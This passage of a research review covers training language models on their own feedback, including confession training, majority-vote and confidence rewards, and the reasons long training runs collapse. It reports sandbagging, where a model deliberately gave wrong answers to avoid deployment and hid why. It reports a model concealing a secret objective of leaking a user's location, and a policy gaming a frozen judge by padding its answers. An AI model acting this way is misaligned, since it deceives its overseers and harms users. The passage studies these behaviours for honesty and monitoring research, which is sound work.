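A later comparison by Barak and colleagues, using a somewhat improved version of the training, shows its effects more directly. Even before training, the model rarely accused itself of things it hadn't done. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had broken a specific requirement. The confessions seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had deliberately given wrong answers because a high score would have prevented its deployment. It often admitted that the answers were wrong, but not why it had given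 them.

Confessions are more useful against deception than against factual error. A model that believes Ma was born in Lyon will report that it answered accurately. OpenAI found that almost all the violations that confessions missed came from ambiguous instructions or from the model not realizing it had made a mistake. The part of the confession about uncertainty may still help when the model presented a guess as fact.

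The reasoning behind confessions also has a limit, because a false report that everything went well can be as hard to check as the answer itself. If a more capable model learns to predict which denials the judge will accept, honesty may no longer be the easiest strategy.

Confessions don't prevent misbehavior either, and OpenAI presents them as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds that training a model to confess changes the same weights that produce its ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. The paper's own method instead trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that are inactive while the main model answers.

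### From factual errors to hidden aims

Training a model to admit factual errors can also make it admit deception. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about 385 high-school questions. In half of the conversations, the assistant answered correctly and confirmed this when asked, and in the other half it gave a wrong answer and then admitted it was false.

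They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider while planning a day trip, and instructed it to keep the objective confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, while the fine-tuned model almost always admitted it. The F1 score for detecting secret objectives rose from 0 to 0.98, and the fine-tuned model falsely admitted to having one in at most 1% of the cases where none existed. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

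This doesn't show that the model got better at recognizing its own hallucinations. The questions were easy, so it could probably already recognize most of the wrong answers in the training data as false, and the training taught it to admit that they were. This may be why the training carried over to secrets. The researchers also trained the model on the wrong answers themselves, deliberately making it less accurate on such questions.

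The secret objectives came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would admit to an objective it acquired during training. The fine-tuned model also pursued the objectives about as successfully as before and was no easier for a monitoring model to catch.

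## How far can a model improve on feedback it produces itself?

A model's own feedback can make its answers more consistent, which raises accuracy when its most common answer is right. It can't correct a false answer that the model gives most of the time. In math, rewards based only on agreement among the model's answers or on its confidence have produced large gains, although long training runs usually end in collapse. Such rewards have helped much less with factual writing, where better results came from checking the model's claims against Wikipedia before training.

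### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about where musicians were born. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other 40, it gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. Its accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

Training then rewards every answer that matches the most common one. If this continues until the model always gives its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%. The model gains 18 points on the first group of questions and loses 8 on the second, where it now gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the 40 questions.

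Before training, the most common answer had a 70% share on every question and was right on 60% of them, so confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points. After training, its share is 100% and its accuracy is still 60%, so the gap is 40 points. Training has also removed right answers that a fact checker could have rewarded. On any of the 40 questions where the most common answer is wrong, twenty samples would originally have included the right answer about 99% of the time, but now they never do.

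He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that such training converges on the initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and every update increases its share. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best policy after one round gives it

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 70% rises to 86% after one full round, 95% after two and 98% after three, whether or not the answer is true. On the 40 questions, the probability of the right answer falls from 20% to about 1%. A KL penalty tied to the original model would stop the rise at 86%, but with a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the first round would raise the 70% to above 99.9%.

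He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 25 math problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

### Rewarding the most common answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a test's questions without using its answers. They call this method test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Responses with that answer get 1 point and all others get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the responses.

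The table shows accuracy before and after training. The first three tests are math, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
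| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The six models in the main comparison gained an average of 24 points on MATH-500 but only about 2 on GPQA. GPQA requires reasoning as well as knowledge, so the small gain there is only indirect evidence about recall.

In the 100-question example, accuracy can't exceed 60%, the share of questions on which the majority is right at the start. On the AMC math problems, however, a model with 1.5 billion parameters finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority answers, so its majority answers must have improved during training.

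A model can improve on feedback it produces itself partly because practice on some problems helps with others, even when the rewards are wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where nearly all the majority answers used as rewards were incorrect, and its accuracy on competition problems still rose. The rewards can't have taught it the right answers, so they probably strengthened general habits. He and colleagues cite research that attributes early gains of this kind to learning the correct output format. Practice helps less with isolated facts, because answering consistently about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace doesn't help a model recall anyone else's.

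Zuo and colleagues found another reason, which they call a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, the majority label was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, and they correctly got 0 points.

False beliefs remove this protection. On the 40 questions in the example, 70% of the responses wrongly get a point and the 20% that are right get nothing, so only the remaining 10% get the correct reward. Agreement is therefore a much better reward when a model's errors are scattered than when it repeats the same error.

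### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, based the reward on the model's confidence in each word. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ possible tokens, it is

$$\text{SC} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_i(j)\right)$$

where $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. If the vocabulary contained only "Paris" and "Lyon", probabilities of 0.5 each would give a score of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51. The score is the same whichever city gets the 0.9.

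The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 math problems and compared self-certainty with two other rewards.

| Reward | Grade-school math | MATH500 | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting program output (CRUXEval) | Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% | 37.7% |
| Match with the correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 40.3% |
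| Match with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% | 39.8% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% | 37.9% |

In math, training with self-certainty came close to training with rewards based on correct answers. It did better on code but barely changed results on academic subjects. Some of the gains from such training come from learning to produce a usable answer at all. A smaller version of the model originally wrote repetitive nonsense in the chat format and solved 0.2% of the grade-school problems, but it solved 71.1% after training with self-certainty.

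### Labels that support one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for agreement across questions instead of among repeated answers to one question. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of claims as true or false. A set of labels $D$ gets the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) \;-\; I(D)$$

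The first term is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ of a claim $x_i$ from the other labels. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true. Without the second term, a set of labels that were all the same could score well.

A program starts by randomly labeling about eight claims. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally when the score falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The model then learns from the finished labels.

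| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Judging solutions to math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are correct answers, except on the third task, where they are individual people's judgements. The TruthfulQA result is for Llama 3.1 70B. The 8B version's result was somewhat further below that of training on correct labels.

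The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence here for self-feedback on truth. It suggests that a large pretrained model can recognize many common misconceptions as false, even though it learned from text that repeats them. However, the test is popular, so Llama may have seen it in pretraining, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether it had. The test also supplies the answers to be judged, so it doesn't show that the model would avoid misconceptions in its own writing.

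*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, offers an explanation for such results. It treats coherence as the joint probability of a model's behavior across many situations. These probabilities come from the pretrained model, which is the best available guide to which patterns are plausible because its training corpus is huge. The paper therefore calls the whole process semi-supervised, although the coherence step uses no labels.

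ICM works only for concepts that are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues created a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. A single factual error may pose a similar difficulty, because the model can infer from labels on claims about other musicians that the task concerns truth, but it can't infer from them where Yo-Yo Ma was born.

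The team also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then used those labels to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

### Why long training runs collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that rewarding consistent answers at first worked about as well as rewarding correct ones. Models then began to optimize for consistency instead of correctness, which risked an eventual collapse in performance.

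He et al. found the same rise and fall with five self-produced rewards on about 17,000 math problems. The majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

How the model collapsed depended on the reward. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favors short responses, so the model wrote less and less. Averaging uncertainty over tokens favors predictable text, so the model repeated itself. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

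Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Test-time training on 40 competition problems was also stable, which may help explain the early successes of TTRL.

A later paper, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), explains why larger sets are riskier. A change that affects all answers in the same way, such as a preference for a certain number, can be rewarded on every problem at once, while a change specific to one problem is rewarded only on that problem. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared change prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse.

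On factual questions, the shared change might be a habit of answering "Paris" whenever the model is unsure of a birthplace. This habit would increase agreement on hundreds of questions, whereas anything the model has learned about a particular musician would affect only one.

### Self-feedback on facts

In Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (KLCF), Li and colleagues train a model to state more of the facts it already knows. The preparation takes three steps:

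1. The starting model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program extracts their claims.
2. Another model checks every claim against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist of about 11 facts per prompt. Supported and refuted claims also train a small truthfulness model, which estimates whether a new claim is true.

Online training then needs no searches. If an answer states $c$ checklist facts correctly, contradicts $d$ and omits $m$, the main part of the reward at the best setting is

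$$\tfrac14 \cdot \frac{c}{c+d+m} \;+\; \tfrac14 \cdot \frac{c}{c+d} \;+\; \tfrac12 \cdot \text{average truthfulness score}$$

Suppose the checklist for Ma has ten facts, and a biography gets six right, contradicts one and omits three. If its average truthfulness score is 0.8, its reward is $0.15 + 0.21 + 0.40 = 0.76$. Smaller terms in the reward encourage readable writing and the right format, and discourage excessive length.

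Li and colleagues also tested rewards based on P(True) and self-certainty, a rare direct test of pure self-feedback on long factual answers. The first four rows of the table start from the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B, and the last three from a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Recall is the number of supported claims per answer divided by 64, capped at 100%.

| Training | FActScore, biographies | Precision, other topics | Recall, other topics |
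|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| P(True) | 52.0% | 71.8% | 23.2% |
| FActScore as the reward | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 48.7% | 76.0% | 40.3% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 52.7% | 77.4% | 39.7% |
| KLCF | 55.7% | 78.3% | 66.8% |

P(True) made answers more precise largely by reducing the number of claims in them, and the number of supported claims fell by more than half. Self-certainty raised precision slightly with little change in recall. KLCF improved both precision and recall, but it also used the Wikipedia checks.

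The checklist was important for preventing short answers. When Li and colleagues used only the truthfulness model, FActScore rose to 69.6%, but recall on a separate set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. With only the checklist, FActScore was 48.8%, barely higher than before training.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a model within its existing knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, so they use Wikipedia to train the truthfulness model. They also say that KLCF, by design, doesn't teach new facts.

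*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies self-feedback to models that answer questions about images. The model writes several responses, and a language model splits them into claims. A labelling model then answers a yes-or-no question about each claim, such as whether a clock in the picture reads about 11:20. In each DPO pair, the response with fewer rejected claims is the preferred one. Training runs for four rounds, each with new responses from the latest model.

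In one experiment, OmniLMM, a model with 12 billion parameters, labelled its own responses. The share of its image descriptions that mentioned nonexistent objects fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. On a broader test judged by people, the share of responses with any hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

Yu and colleagues also compared labelling models while training a different model, LLaVA 1.5 7B. Before training, 54.5% of its descriptions contained invented objects.

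| Source of the labels | Pairs that people agreed with | Descriptions with invented objects after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion parameters | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| OmniLMM, 12 billion parameters | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Scoring whole responses instead of claims | 66.7% | 53.1% |

A larger labeller helped, but checking one claim at a time helped more. The study didn't compare training the same model on its own labels with training it on another model's labels, so it doesn't show how much is lost when a model judges itself.

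This task is easier than recalling facts because the image is still available. A model that wrongly described a clock can process the image again to answer a specific question, much as a summary checker can reread the article.

### The case for and against self-feedback

The simplest argument for self-feedback is that it uses fewer resources. Measuring agreement or confidence requires no fact checker, and even KLCF scores an answer in about 2 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore, with both running in parallel. KLCF also requires about 20 hours of preparation, but developers can reuse the results.

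Self-feedback can also work where no reference exists or where people judge poorly. In the blog-post task, people were right only 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy. ICM reached about 80% by using patterns the model had already learned. Similarly, a model may contain many facts that it states only some of the time, like the first 60 in the example, and training can make it state them reliably.

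The main objection to self-produced feedback is that the judge shares the model's false beliefs. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority answer can reflect a systematic bias. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that one kind of error in majority-vote labels can't generally be identified or corrected without outside supervision.

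A model's own feedback can't supply a fact the model never learned. If the judge changes along with the policy, errors in one round affect the labels for the next.

These objections don't apply equally to every use. A short training run on a subject where the majority answer is usually right may improve the model a lot with little risk. But a developer needs some correct answers to know that the majority is usually right. The developer also needs them to stop training before it collapses, because the model's own reward can keep rising while its accuracy falls.

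### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Keeping the judge fixed prevents it from drifting, but the policy can learn to exploit it. Zhao and colleagues tried scoring self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. Around step 100, the policy learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. In the same experiment, a judge that changed with the policy stayed stable. RLAIF-V used a fixed labeller successfully, but for only four rounds of DPO, and its yes-or-no checks rewarded padding less.

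*Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to a "self-consistent illusion", in which the policy judges itself from a single view of the data. Adding a second view and separating the reward from the current policy made training more stable. A second view of a question can expose answers that depend on accidental details of the prompt, but it is less likely to help if the model gives the same wrong answer to every phrasing, such as "Lyon" for Ma's birthplace.

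**Outside checks.** *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from a tool to the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training rewards it. KLCF instead checks once, before training. Checking only a few questions would take less work, but it would correct few errors because correcting one fact does little to correct others. In the 100-question example, checking ten questions at random would reveal about four false beliefs and leave the other 36 in place, though the developer would still learn that many of the model's confident answers are wrong.

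He et al. tested self-checking on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, and training on those judgments worked much better than rewarding confidence. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The puzzle suits this approach because the model can check a solution by redoing the arithmetic.

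**Using a different model as judge** helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a second model's usual answers are also right on 60 of the 100 questions, and its errors are independent of the first model's. Both models are then right on 36 questions and both wrong on 16. If training uses only the questions where they agree, at least $36/52 \approx 69\%$ of the labels are right, rising to 100% if the models never give the same wrong answer. If both models learned the same errors from similar text, they agree on all 100 questions, and 40 of the labels are still wrong.
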